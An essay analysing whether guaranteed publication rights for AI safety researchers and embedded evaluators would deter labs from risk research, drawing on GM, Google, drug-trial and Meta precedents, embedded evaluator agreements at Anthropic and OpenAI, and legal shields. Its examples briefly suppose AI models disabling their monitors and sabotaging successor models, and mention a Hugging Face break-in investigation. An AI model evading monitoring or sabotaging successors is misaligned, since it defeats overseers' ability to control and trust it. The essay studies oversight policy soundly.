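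GM had a reasonable case for some of this. The slides contrast "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" with a report that a car's wipers ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, and the wiper report is much more useful to an engineer. GM also told staff to make sure the risks they identified were dealt with, and the same session covered the causes and costs of earlier recalls in some detail. However, GM's examples of unhelpful comments include a driver's warning that a fault was dangerous and had almost caused an accident. A manager with hundreds of reports to read needs to know which faults could kill someone, and a neutral description may not make that clear.

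The wording also mattered legally, because a US manufacturer must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety-related defect. An engineer who wrote "condition" instead of "safety-related defect" avoided words that would suggest the five days had begun. When the settlement was announced, the head of NHTSA (2014) said GM had discouraged words that engineers need when reporting a suspected problem to their superiors. GM had to disavow the guidance in its training indefinitely, although most of its other obligations lasted three years.

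This doesn't prove that the list delayed the recall. NHTSA penalised GM for reporting late, and the people in that training session worked on headliners and floor mats. The slides are better evidence that a company can keep all its measurements and still make it harder for its managers to learn which ones are alarming.

The slides also contain an example of fear of lawsuits counting against research itself. NHTSA had wanted a survey to find out why some vehicles shifted from park into reverse. In a 1999 memo on whether to do it, a senior manager in DaimlerChrysler's safety office listed as a "significant risk" that the survey could lend "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". Lawyers for someone named Mraz later used the memo at trial. The memo is evidence of what a manager considered, but doesn't establish that the company refused to do the survey.

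GM reproduced the story under the heading "State only the Facts", apparently as a warning about careless writing. But an engineer could follow that advice and still recommend against a survey for the same reason, without writing the reason down. If companies learn to record less, outsiders will find it harder to prove that those companies study less.

### Google's disappearing chats

The documents at issue in Google's recent antitrust cases concerned business rather than science, but the cases show how courts respond when a company lets its records be deleted. According to a 2023 motion by the US Department of Justice, Google's internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours if "history" was off, which was the default for all one-on-one chats. With history on, Google generally kept messages for 30 days to 18 months. The government also objected to Google's "Communicate with Care" training,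 which it said encouraged employees to include in-house lawyers on sensitive messages (Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*). A company can then claim legal privilege over a message even if nobody wanted the lawyer's advice.

Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant documents. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google over its app store and complained that Google had let chats disappear after this duty began. Google replied that it had taken reasonable steps, and that the plaintiffs already had a "massive corpus" of e-mails, contracts and presentations. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Judge James Donato's answer that Google had left each employee to decide which chats to keep.

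Donato found that Google had willfully failed to preserve the chats. In a later order (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), he wrote that the trial had produced even more troubling evidence. Employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed privilege, and staff widely understood that they should discuss sensitive topics without leaving a record. As a penalty, Donato told the jurors they could infer that the deleted messages would have hurt Google's case, according to TheBlaze's *Never seen anything so egregious*, which relays a report by The Verge. The jury found for Epic.

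Google fared better on this point in the two federal antitrust cases, though it lost both. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search. He criticised how far the company went to avoid leaving written evidence for regulators and opponents in court, but did not penalise it, because he had found Google liable without needing to assume anything about the missing chats (ABA Journal). In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled against Google over advertising technology. She wrote that its handling of evidence and misuse of privilege "may well be sanctionable", but declined to sanction it for much the same reason as Mehta (Bloomberg Government, *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*).

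Google lost all three cases despite its disappearing chats, but the chats may still have helped it. Mehta connected Google's habits with the lack of openly anticompetitive documents in the search case, according to Above the Law's *Maybe Don't Tweet That Destroying Evidence Subject to Lit Hold* (2024). In a closer case, the absence of such documents could decide the outcome. A company's lawyers might also notice that only Donato imposed a penalty, and that he imposed it over typed messages. Google would have had nothing to preserve if its employees had spoken in person instead.

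### Testing AI models under privilege

Lawyers now give AI companies similar advice about keeping test results out of court. Much of it concerns red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke call red teaming essential but note that doing it properly leaves a considerable paper trail, which an opponent could later use to show that the company knew of a flaw.

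Their solution is to do some of the testing under legal privilege. An outside law firm hires the testers, with a letter stating that the purpose is legal advice. The testers' reports connect each finding to a possible legal liability, and as few employees as possible read them. A separate team does the ordinary testing. After a data breach, the retailer Target similarly ran one investigation for business purposes and another under its outside lawyers, and a court treated the second as privileged.

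Law firms already do some of this testing. DLA Piper's *Legal red teaming, one year in* (2025) describes its lawyers trying to get unlawful answers out of a shopping assistant and chatbots for patients and doctors. The firm presents the work as a way to catch legal problems before a product's release, which is a good reason to do it. But if a client also wanted to keep the results confidential, Eichen and colleagues say that having outside lawyers run the tests offers the clearest path to privilege.

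Courts have reached different results so far. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal magistrate judge in California ruled in 2026 that data from bias tests done at a lawyer's direction was protected from discovery (Favro, in *AI Governance*). A court in New York rejected OpenAI's claim of privilege over a spreadsheet in which employees described and evaluated ChatGPT's responses to prompts, although OpenAI said its in-house lawyers had directed the work (Mondaq). HaystackID's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes a ruling that OpenAI couldn't withhold certain Slack messages about its models' technical issues and risks, because they didn't contain legal advice. OpenAI won on some of the other documents.

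According to Eichen and colleagues, most courts ask whether the main purpose of a communication was to get legal advice. A test for racial bias in hiring software easily meets that standard, since discrimination is illegal. It would be harder to claim that a test of whether a model sabotages its successor was mainly legal work. As governments pass laws on AI safety, a lab may be able to say that it ran such a test to find out whether it was complying, which could make some of its research easier to hide.

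Even when privilege applies, it protects only communications with lawyers, and the underlying facts remain open to discovery. An opposing lawyer can ask a researcher under oath how often the model disabled its monitor, even if the researcher knows the figure only from a privileged report. A company can also lose privilege altogether if a judge finds that it misused its lawyers, as happened to Meta in the District of Columbia.

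A company can also lose privilege by publishing. If it releases a flattering part of a privileged report, a court may decide that fairness requires it to hand over the rest. Eichen and colleagues conclude that it is safest to disclose nothing, or very little, from privileged testing to regulators or the public. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) warns companies that using AI-based tests to support their case in court can expose related material, so they need to control who runs the tests and what gets logged. A lab that followed this advice closely would publish less of both its good and bad news. Its engineers could also find it harder to fix flaws, because the few people allowed to read about a flaw may not include the person who needs to fix it.

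### What a lab could leave unwritten

A Google employee could discuss a business deal without writing anything down, but researchers can't experiment on an AI model without creating records. To measure how often a model disables its monitor, they have to write code, run the model through many tasks and store what it did, all before anyone has an opinion about the results. A lab could delete these records early, but it needs them to check whether a fix worked and to compare the next model with the current one. Deleting them is also riskier for OpenAI and Anthropic now that both face lawsuits and formal demands for documents from the Federal Trade Commission.

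The lab can more easily avoid recording what people think of the results. Suppose a model disables its monitor in 45 out of 3,000 tasks, and a spreadsheet records the rate as 1.5%. At a meeting, the researchers tell the head of safety that the worst cases look deliberate and that the company should delay the release. If nobody takes notes, the lab's files contain the number but no sign that anybody found it alarming. A record of those judgments would help a plaintiff seeking punitive damages.

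An outside expert who obtained the logs could recover part of what was left out by reading the 45 cases and judging how serious they look. AI could make this much less work, since labs already use models to search enormous numbers of transcripts for misbehavior. But no analysis of the logs can establish that the head of safety heard the recommendation and rejected it, so the plaintiff would need someone who was in the room to testify to that.

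AI tools also make it harder for researchers to avoid leaving a record of their thinking. Cox warns that the other side in a lawsuit will ask for the prompts people type into a chatbot. In *United States v. Heppner*, prosecutors argued that privilege didn't cover documents a defendant had generated with Claude, and Cox concludes that intending to consult a lawyer later isn't enough to make such documents privileged. A safety researcher who asks a chatbot whether a result looks serious has put the question in writing and probably received a written answer.

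### How a publication right changes the incentive

A publication right could give a lab more reason to keep fewer records, because written judgments are easier to publish, and to demand in court, than unwritten ones. But it could also make keeping fewer records a poor defense, since a researcher who is free to publish can write down what the lab left out.

Suppose a safety team judges a hazard to be severe, and the lab would lose 10 units if that judgment came out. Writing it down is worth 1.2 units to the lab, because the next team will know about it. If a written judgment comes out with probability w and a spoken one with probability s, keeping it oral reduces the lab's expected loss by 10(w − s). The lab therefore does better by not writing it down when w − s is greater than 0.12. The numbers in this example are invented.

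| Situation | w (written) | s (spoken) | Saving from keeping it oral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lab has discretion | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| Publication right, and researchers can use the test data | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Publication right, but researchers can't use the test data | 0.6 | 0.1 | 5.0 |

When the lab has discretion, it keeps the judgment oral because doing so saves 1.5, more than the 1.2 that a written record is worth. With a publication right and access to the data, the saving falls to 1.0 and the lab writes the judgment down. If researchers have the right but lose access to the data, perhaps because they have changed teams or left, they can offer only their memories, and the saving rises to 5.0. The lab then has a much stronger reason to avoid writing. In this example, the right's effect on record-keeping depends on whether researchers can support what they publish with the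 logs and results.

A written judgment may be more damaging in court than a researcher's paper, though the example treats them as equal. A memo to the head of safety proves that a manager knew of the danger on a certain date, while a paper published a year later mainly proves what the company knew from then on, unless it describes the earlier meeting. So a lab worried about punitive damages could still prefer to keep the judgment oral, even if it expected the researcher to publish the finding.

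But a lab that expects its researchers to publish has more reason to keep records. If a researcher publishes a claim that managers ignored a warning, the company will want documents showing that they discussed it, ordered more tests and fixed the problem. Without those documents, the public would have only the researcher's account and the managers' account, and might well believe the researcher.

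Privileged testing would be harder to reconcile with the right to publish. The privilege belongs to the company, and an employee ordinarily can't waive it. If the right exempted privileged work, a lab could keep its most sensitive tests unpublished by having a law firm commission them. If the right covered privileged work, a researcher's paper would give every potential plaintiff the main findings, even if a court kept the underlying report privileged. The lab's lawyers would then have a new reason to advise against running the test.

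## Where outside researchers were promised publication

The companies in those lawsuits were protecting their own files, and none is known to have promised anyone the freedom to publish. Drug companies, Meta and, since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside researchers that freedom or bargained with them over its terms. These cases come closer to a publication right than anything in the court records. The main difference between outside researchers and employees is that a company can get rid of an outsider by not inviting them back, but has to fire an employee.

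### Drug trials before and after 2001

In 1987 Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, the leading drug for an underactive thyroid, with three competing products. Synthroid's maker paid for the study, and the contract forbade her to publish without the company's written consent. She found that Synthroid was no better than its rivals. Drummond Rennie, an editor at JAMA, described what followed in *Thyroid Storm* (1997). Boots, which had taken over the drug, spent years attacking the study. In January 1995, when JAMA was about to publish Dong's paper, Boots invoked the contract. The university's lawyers wouldn't defend Dong if the company sued, so she withdrew the paper. JAMA published it in April 1997, after the Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute.

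A publication right would have made the result public at least two years earlier. But the maker presumably paid for the comparison because it expected Synthroid to win, and it knew it could block the paper if Synthroid lost. If Dong had been free to publish from the start, the company might not have funded the study.

In September 2001 the editors of several leading medical journals tried to make such contracts unworkable. In *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, they said they would refuse papers from studies in which the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Drug companies had reason to comply, since a favorable trial in a prestigious journal helps sell the drug. No editor has similar power over AI labs, which can announce their results on their own websites.

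Sponsors could respond to such a demand by moving their trials away from universities, as they had already done for other reasons. Thomas Bodenheimer reported in *Uneasy Alliance*, a 2000 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, that academic centres' share of the industry's trial money had fallen steeply during the 1990s as commercial research firms and doctors in private practice took over much of the work. This shift came before the editors' demand, and sponsors made it mainly for speed and cost, because universities were slow to approve contracts and recruit patients. It shows that companies can move research on a large scale, but not that publication rights led them to do so.

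The editors' demand also left sponsors plenty of influence. *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry* (Mello, Clarridge and Studdert, 2005) surveyed the administrators who negotiate these contracts at American medical schools. The great majority said they would reject a clause that let the sponsor decide whether to publish. They were divided over less obvious controls, such as letting the sponsor draft the paper, insert its own statistical analysis, or stop researchers from sharing data after the trial. Many also felt that competition for research money pushed them to compromise.

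Readers of the finished papers usually couldn't tell what publication terms the researchers had agreed to. *Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared the protocols of Danish trials from the mid-1990s with the resulting papers. Most of the protocols restricted publication, but none of the papers mentioned the restrictions. Protocols from 2004, after the editors' demand, contained similar terms. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) found that sponsors of trials in Switzerland, Germany and Canada commonly kept a right to review or reject manuscripts.

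Clinical trials are therefore good evidence that a company can weaken a publication right without openly refusing it. They are much weaker evidence about whether such a right leads companies to do less research, because a company generally can't sell a new drug without trials. An AI lab has more freedom to skip a study whose result it fears.

### Meta's 2020 election study

Meta's study of how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election is a better comparison because it was voluntary. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led a group of outside academics who worked with Meta's researchers. The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their planned analyses in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta said it had no authority to restrict their findings, although it could check drafts for breaches of privacy or the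 law. Meta employees handled the raw data.

The first four papers appeared in Science and Nature in July 2023. In one experiment, users who had agreed to take part saw their feeds in chronological order for about three months, instead of in the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. They spent less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but the researchers detected no change in political polarisation. Two other experiments, which removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on polarisation either. The fourth paper found that liberals and conservatives saw largely separate political news on Facebook, and that most of the stories fact-checkers had rated false circulated among conservatives.

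Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), he judged the research rigorous but argued that it shouldn't be a model for future collaborations. In his view, researchers who are independent only because the company allows it aren't really independent. The academics relied on Meta's staff to explain what data existed and how the platforms worked, so they could miss questions they didn't know enough to ask.

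Bagchi and colleagues (2024) raised a problem in Science that illustrates his concern. Around the election, Meta had introduced emergency changes to its algorithm to reduce misinformation. The experiment therefore compared chronological feeds with a temporary version of the algorithm, a problem that the academics' freedom to publish did not fix.

Meta didn't run a similar project for the 2024 election, which critics of publication rights could read as a sign that letting outsiders publish freely had deterred it. Embarrassment is a weak explanation, though, because most of the findings suited Meta, which had long denied that its products polarised people. The project was also demanding and slow, with the first papers coming out nearly three years after the election they covered. By then Meta had cut thousands of jobs and started showing users less political content.

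Another version of the deterrence argument fits better. A company with a good result has less to gain from another study and more to lose. After 2023, published evidence favored Meta, and new results might have contradicted it. This could explain why Meta decided against a second study even though the first went well, but so could the cost.

### The bargaining over embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Labs had already let outsiders publish on more limited terms. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and wrote each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its public report.

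In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) described private negotiations in which both companies had sought significant control over publications. Two people familiar with the talks said Anthropic and OpenAI were still asking for strict editorial control as late as 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

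According to these sources, the companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. An engineer might well be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague were watching.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

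OpenAI's denial does not rule out substantial control over what evaluators publish. Some evaluators already work under contracts that can bar them from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent, and Reuters saw a contract of this kind. Most of what an evaluator learns inside a lab is confidential, so a company that applied such a clause strictly could block nearly any finding without claiming a right to edit the report.

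Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower work and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

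OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The table compares these two arrangements with two of Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of print |
| --- | --- | --- |
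| METR, at Anthropic | Six people, with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Narrowly defined categories of information |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | The report itself, because Anthropic must approve it |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
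| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results about internal-only models |

Evaluators who do equally good work may be able to publish different amounts of it, depending on their terms. Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model disables its monitor in 1.5% of tasks. METR could presumably publish the rate if the model were Anthropic's, though perhaps not the details of the training method that caused the behavior. SecureBio would need permission to publish a comparable result in its own field. Transluce couldn't publish the rate at all if OpenAI used the model only internally, although it would give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

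Neither company refused to have evaluators once publication was under discussion, but both tried to negotiate a weaker right to publish. A lab loses less by doing this than by giving up the research. The companies could negotiate because the promise was voluntary. A law that fixed the terms would remove this option, so a lab that disliked them would have more reason to study less, record less or move the work. The talks are therefore only mild evidence against the objection that guaranteed rights would discourage risk research.

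### What evaluators are allowed to see

In September Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a report by NPR, describes much narrower access. When contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time.

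These rules also affect what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about one of OpenAI's models. Under terms quoted by TheZvi, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of an employee's mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company the first chance to stop a true story that exists only in people's memories. If staff had learned to write less down, those memories would be the most important evidence.

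OpenAI also limited what the evaluators would study. METR's first assessment will cover misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). TheZvi adds that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Even with full editorial freedom, an evaluator can't report on subjects outside its scope, though these are pilots, and starting small is a reasonable way to test an arrangement.

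OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had planned a two-day visit for the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but the work took six days over three visits. According to Reuters, OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the researchers could have published a report without a large part of the evidence, and they might not have known how much was missing.

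### Publishing a conclusion without the evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows what a fairly strong arrangement can achieve and where redaction weakens it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed that Anthropic's models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is at least close to an adverse finding, and Anthropic didn't stop METR from publishing it.

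METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Without an outsider who could read both versions and write about them, the public would have had only the more confident one.

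Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report mentioned earlier, explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study that information and give the public their conclusions.

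This works if the public trusts the evaluator and the evaluator's judgment is sound. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgment, and that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have settled methods. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside scientists who might prefer a different interpretation can't argue for it without seeing the evidence.

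Earlier redactions did less harm. METR (2025) read both the full and the redacted versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage and found the redactions justified on balance. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the cuts did not affect its conclusions. In November, however, the commercially valuable facts were largely the same as the evidence about risk. This overlap will probably become more common as labs use AI to do more of their own research, because describing how fast they are moving can also help a rival catch up.

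Redaction may also help to keep research going, because a lab that can remove trade secrets has less to lose from publication and so less reason to refuse a study. In the earlier calculation, this would lower L, the lab's loss when a finding becomes public, without making the finding less likely to come out. But if redactions hide most of the evidence, the lab can easily dispute the conclusion. Anthropic's terms at least let METR challenge redactions publicly, which makes a plainly self-serving one more embarrassing.

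A company can delay a finding instead of cutting it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for "responsible disclosure periods". A short delay makes sense if attackers could use the finding to break a safeguard. It is harder to justify if the finding shows that a lab's public safety claims are wrong, because customers may keep relying on those claims until the finding is published.

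### Who gets invited

The company usually chooses who evaluates it. In September Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture also runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't yet exist. Accenture may do the job honestly, but it has more to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic than a nonprofit that takes no money from the company.

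Some of the groups OpenAI chose are more independent than others. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. TheZvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be misleading to count it equally with METR's in a tally of outsiders who are free to publish.

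A company can influence evaluators without turning away critical ones. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio has some reason to avoid conflict during that review, even if nobody at Anthropic intends to punish criticism. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The medical school administrators who felt pressure to compromise with drug companies were in much the same position.

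The Hugging Face report contains the most direct evidence of this pressure. METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they said the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

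Experienced evaluators took the objection to publication rights seriously enough to let it affect what they wrote. This shows that fear that a lab will allow less research can weaken a publication even when its authors control the text, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI would have stopped inviting the evaluators after a blunter report. Researchers on a lab's own staff might make the same calculation under a publication right, worrying that one harsh paper would lead the lab to block their colleagues' studies the next year. The dismissals at OpenAI, whatever their true cause, would probably strengthen that worry.

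Anthropic's treatment of METR suggests the opposite. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the analysis and said that a survey Anthropic had cited had problems, including its sample size and framing, and provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic nonetheless gave METR the most generous access it has announced for any outside evaluator.

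This example covers only one company and one evaluator, at a time when the Hugging Face break-in had made outside scrutiny a political issue. Turning METR away after a critical review would have drawn attention, and Anthropic had just asked the rest of the industry to accept evaluators. More than 200 researchers had also signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. A lab might be less patient with a critic unknown to the public.

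Transluce's pilot should provide a more detailed record. Transluce staff were due to start work at OpenAI in early December 2026, and the organisation has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. The two organisations also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. If Transluce publishes unflattering findings and the second assessment is then scaled back or cancelled, critics of publication rights will have a clearer example of deterrence at an AI lab than any so far. They would still need to rule out other reasons for the change.

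## Protecting findings from use in lawsuits

Redaction makes publication less risky for a lab, but readers get less of the evidence. A liability shield, a rule that limits how courts and regulators can use a company's own findings against it, could reduce the risk without cutting anything from the paper.

Existing shields rely on secrecy, inadmissibility or leniency. Secrecy prevents the public and the other side in a lawsuit from reading a finding. Inadmissibility lets everyone read the finding but stops a plaintiff from using it to prove that the company was at fault. Leniency reduces the penalty for a company that finds, reports and fixes a problem. Secrecy doesn't fit a publication right, because publishing a finding ends its secrecy. This is a problem for supporters of the right, since much of the experience with shields comes from those that rely on secrecy.

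### The privilege that most courts refused

The "self-critical analysis" privilege, which covers an organisation's candid reviews of its own conduct, originated in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970). Frank Bredice had died at the hospital in December 1966, and the plaintiff in a malpractice suit demanded the minutes and reports of any hospital committee that had looked into his death. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia protected the committees' reviews. According to Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?*, the judge reasoned that doctors couldn't criticise each other constructively in "an atmosphere of apprehension" about malpractice suits. A plaintiff could still overcome the privilege by showing exceptional necessity.

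The judge's prediction resembles the one that opponents of publication rights make today. The Supreme Court was less convinced by a similar argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), in which a university refused to give a federal agency its confidential reviews of a professor it had turned down for tenure. The justices accepted that some reviewers might become less candid, but thought that others might back up their opinions with specific examples. Olinsky (2007) notes that many lower courts have treated this decision as discouraging the *Bredice* privilege.

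Judges have disagreed even within a single district. In *Spencer Savings Bank v. Excell Mortgage Corp* (1997), the federal district court in New Jersey held that federal common law contained no such privilege, and a savings bank had to hand over its loan review committee's reports. Nine years later, another magistrate judge in the district used the privilege to protect a report that PricewaterhouseCoopers had written to help the drug company Amersham comply with marketing rules. *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege*, an essay by Lindsay, a judge, and Solbakken, describes the privilege as having led a "badgered existence" in their circuit. According to Foley & Lardner, most federal appeals courts have refused to adopt it wholesale.

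A legal privilege that varies from judge to judge would do little to encourage research, because a lab has to decide whether to run a study long before it knows which judge might rule on the results. Even a reliable privilege would stop protecting the lab once its researchers published.

### Precedents that leave the facts public

American law already makes evidence of repairs inadmissible for some purposes. Suppose a tenant falls on a broken stair and the landlord then mends it. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars the tenant from using the repair to prove that the landlord was negligent or that the stair was defective. Without this rule, landlords might leave stairs broken until the lawsuit was over. The tenant can still cite the repair for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim that the stair was impossible to fix. The repair isn't secret,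 since anyone can look at the stair.

The rule would need to be broader to protect AI safety research, because labs do much of that research before anyone is hurt. A 1997 committee note reproduced in the US Code (2010) explains that the rule covers only changes made after the injury that led to the lawsuit. If a lab fixed a flaw in March and an older version of its model hurt somebody in April, the victim could tell the jury about the March fix.

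Rule 407 also doesn't define which measures count, and judges have read it differently. It clearly protects a repair, but it may not protect a paper explaining why the repair was necessary. The Texas Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* bars plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove a defect, but lets them use a manufacturer's written notice of the defect to a purchaser. An adverse finding is more like the notice than the repair, so a rule protecting publications would have to exclude the kind of evidence that Texas deliberately allows.

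American aviation combines leniency with publication. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses through a confidential system run by NASA. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then adds reports to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

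Part of NASA's reporting system would transfer poorly to AI. A near-miss report can still be useful after NASA removes the airline's name, but a paper about a flaw in a particular model usually identifies the company. Pilots also report events they have already witnessed, whereas a lab must decide whether to spend money looking for a danger. The system is therefore better evidence that leniency can get people to share what they know than that it can get them to look for risks.

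### Companies that reported themselves to the EPA

Environmental audits are closer to the decision an AI lab faces, because a company chooses whether to look for its own violations. In the 1990s several American companies, the best known being the brewer Coors, investigated their own pollution, reported violations that regulators might never have found, and received large fines. Other companies called for protection, and many states passed laws that kept audits out of court or gave immunity to companies that reported and corrected their violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) lists 26 states with such laws by August 2001, 20 of which offered both protections.

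The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objected to what it called "secrecy and amnesty" and offered leniency instead. Its 1995 Audit Policy divides a fine into the money a company saved by breaking the rules, which it must still pay, and a "gravity" portion that punishes the violation. The EPA waives the whole gravity portion if the company found the violation through systematic audits, reported it within 21 days, corrected it within 60 and took steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes violations that caused, or might cause, serious harm.

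The EPA considered the number of companies using the policy a success. To see what those companies reported, Pfaff and Sanchirico compared 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with thousands of ordinary EPA enforcement cases. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations in the Audit Policy cases but only 17.0% in the ordinary ones. The average proposed fine per violation, before any reduction, was $5,674 under the policy, compared with $17,800 in ordinary administrative cases. In one case, the telephone company GTE reported 600 violations, 511 of which were failures to notify authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid.

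The way the EPA reduced fines could explain much of this. Suppose a company faces a $100,000 fine for a paperwork violation that saved it almost nothing, and gravity makes up 98% of the fine, as it did in GTE's case. If the company reports the violation, it pays $2,000, so reporting makes sense whenever the EPA has more than a 2% chance of discovering it anyway. If the company had instead saved $60,000 by not fixing a leak, gravity might be only 40% of a $100,000 fine. It would then pay $60,000 after reporting, so it would do better to stay silent unless the chance of discovery was above 60%.

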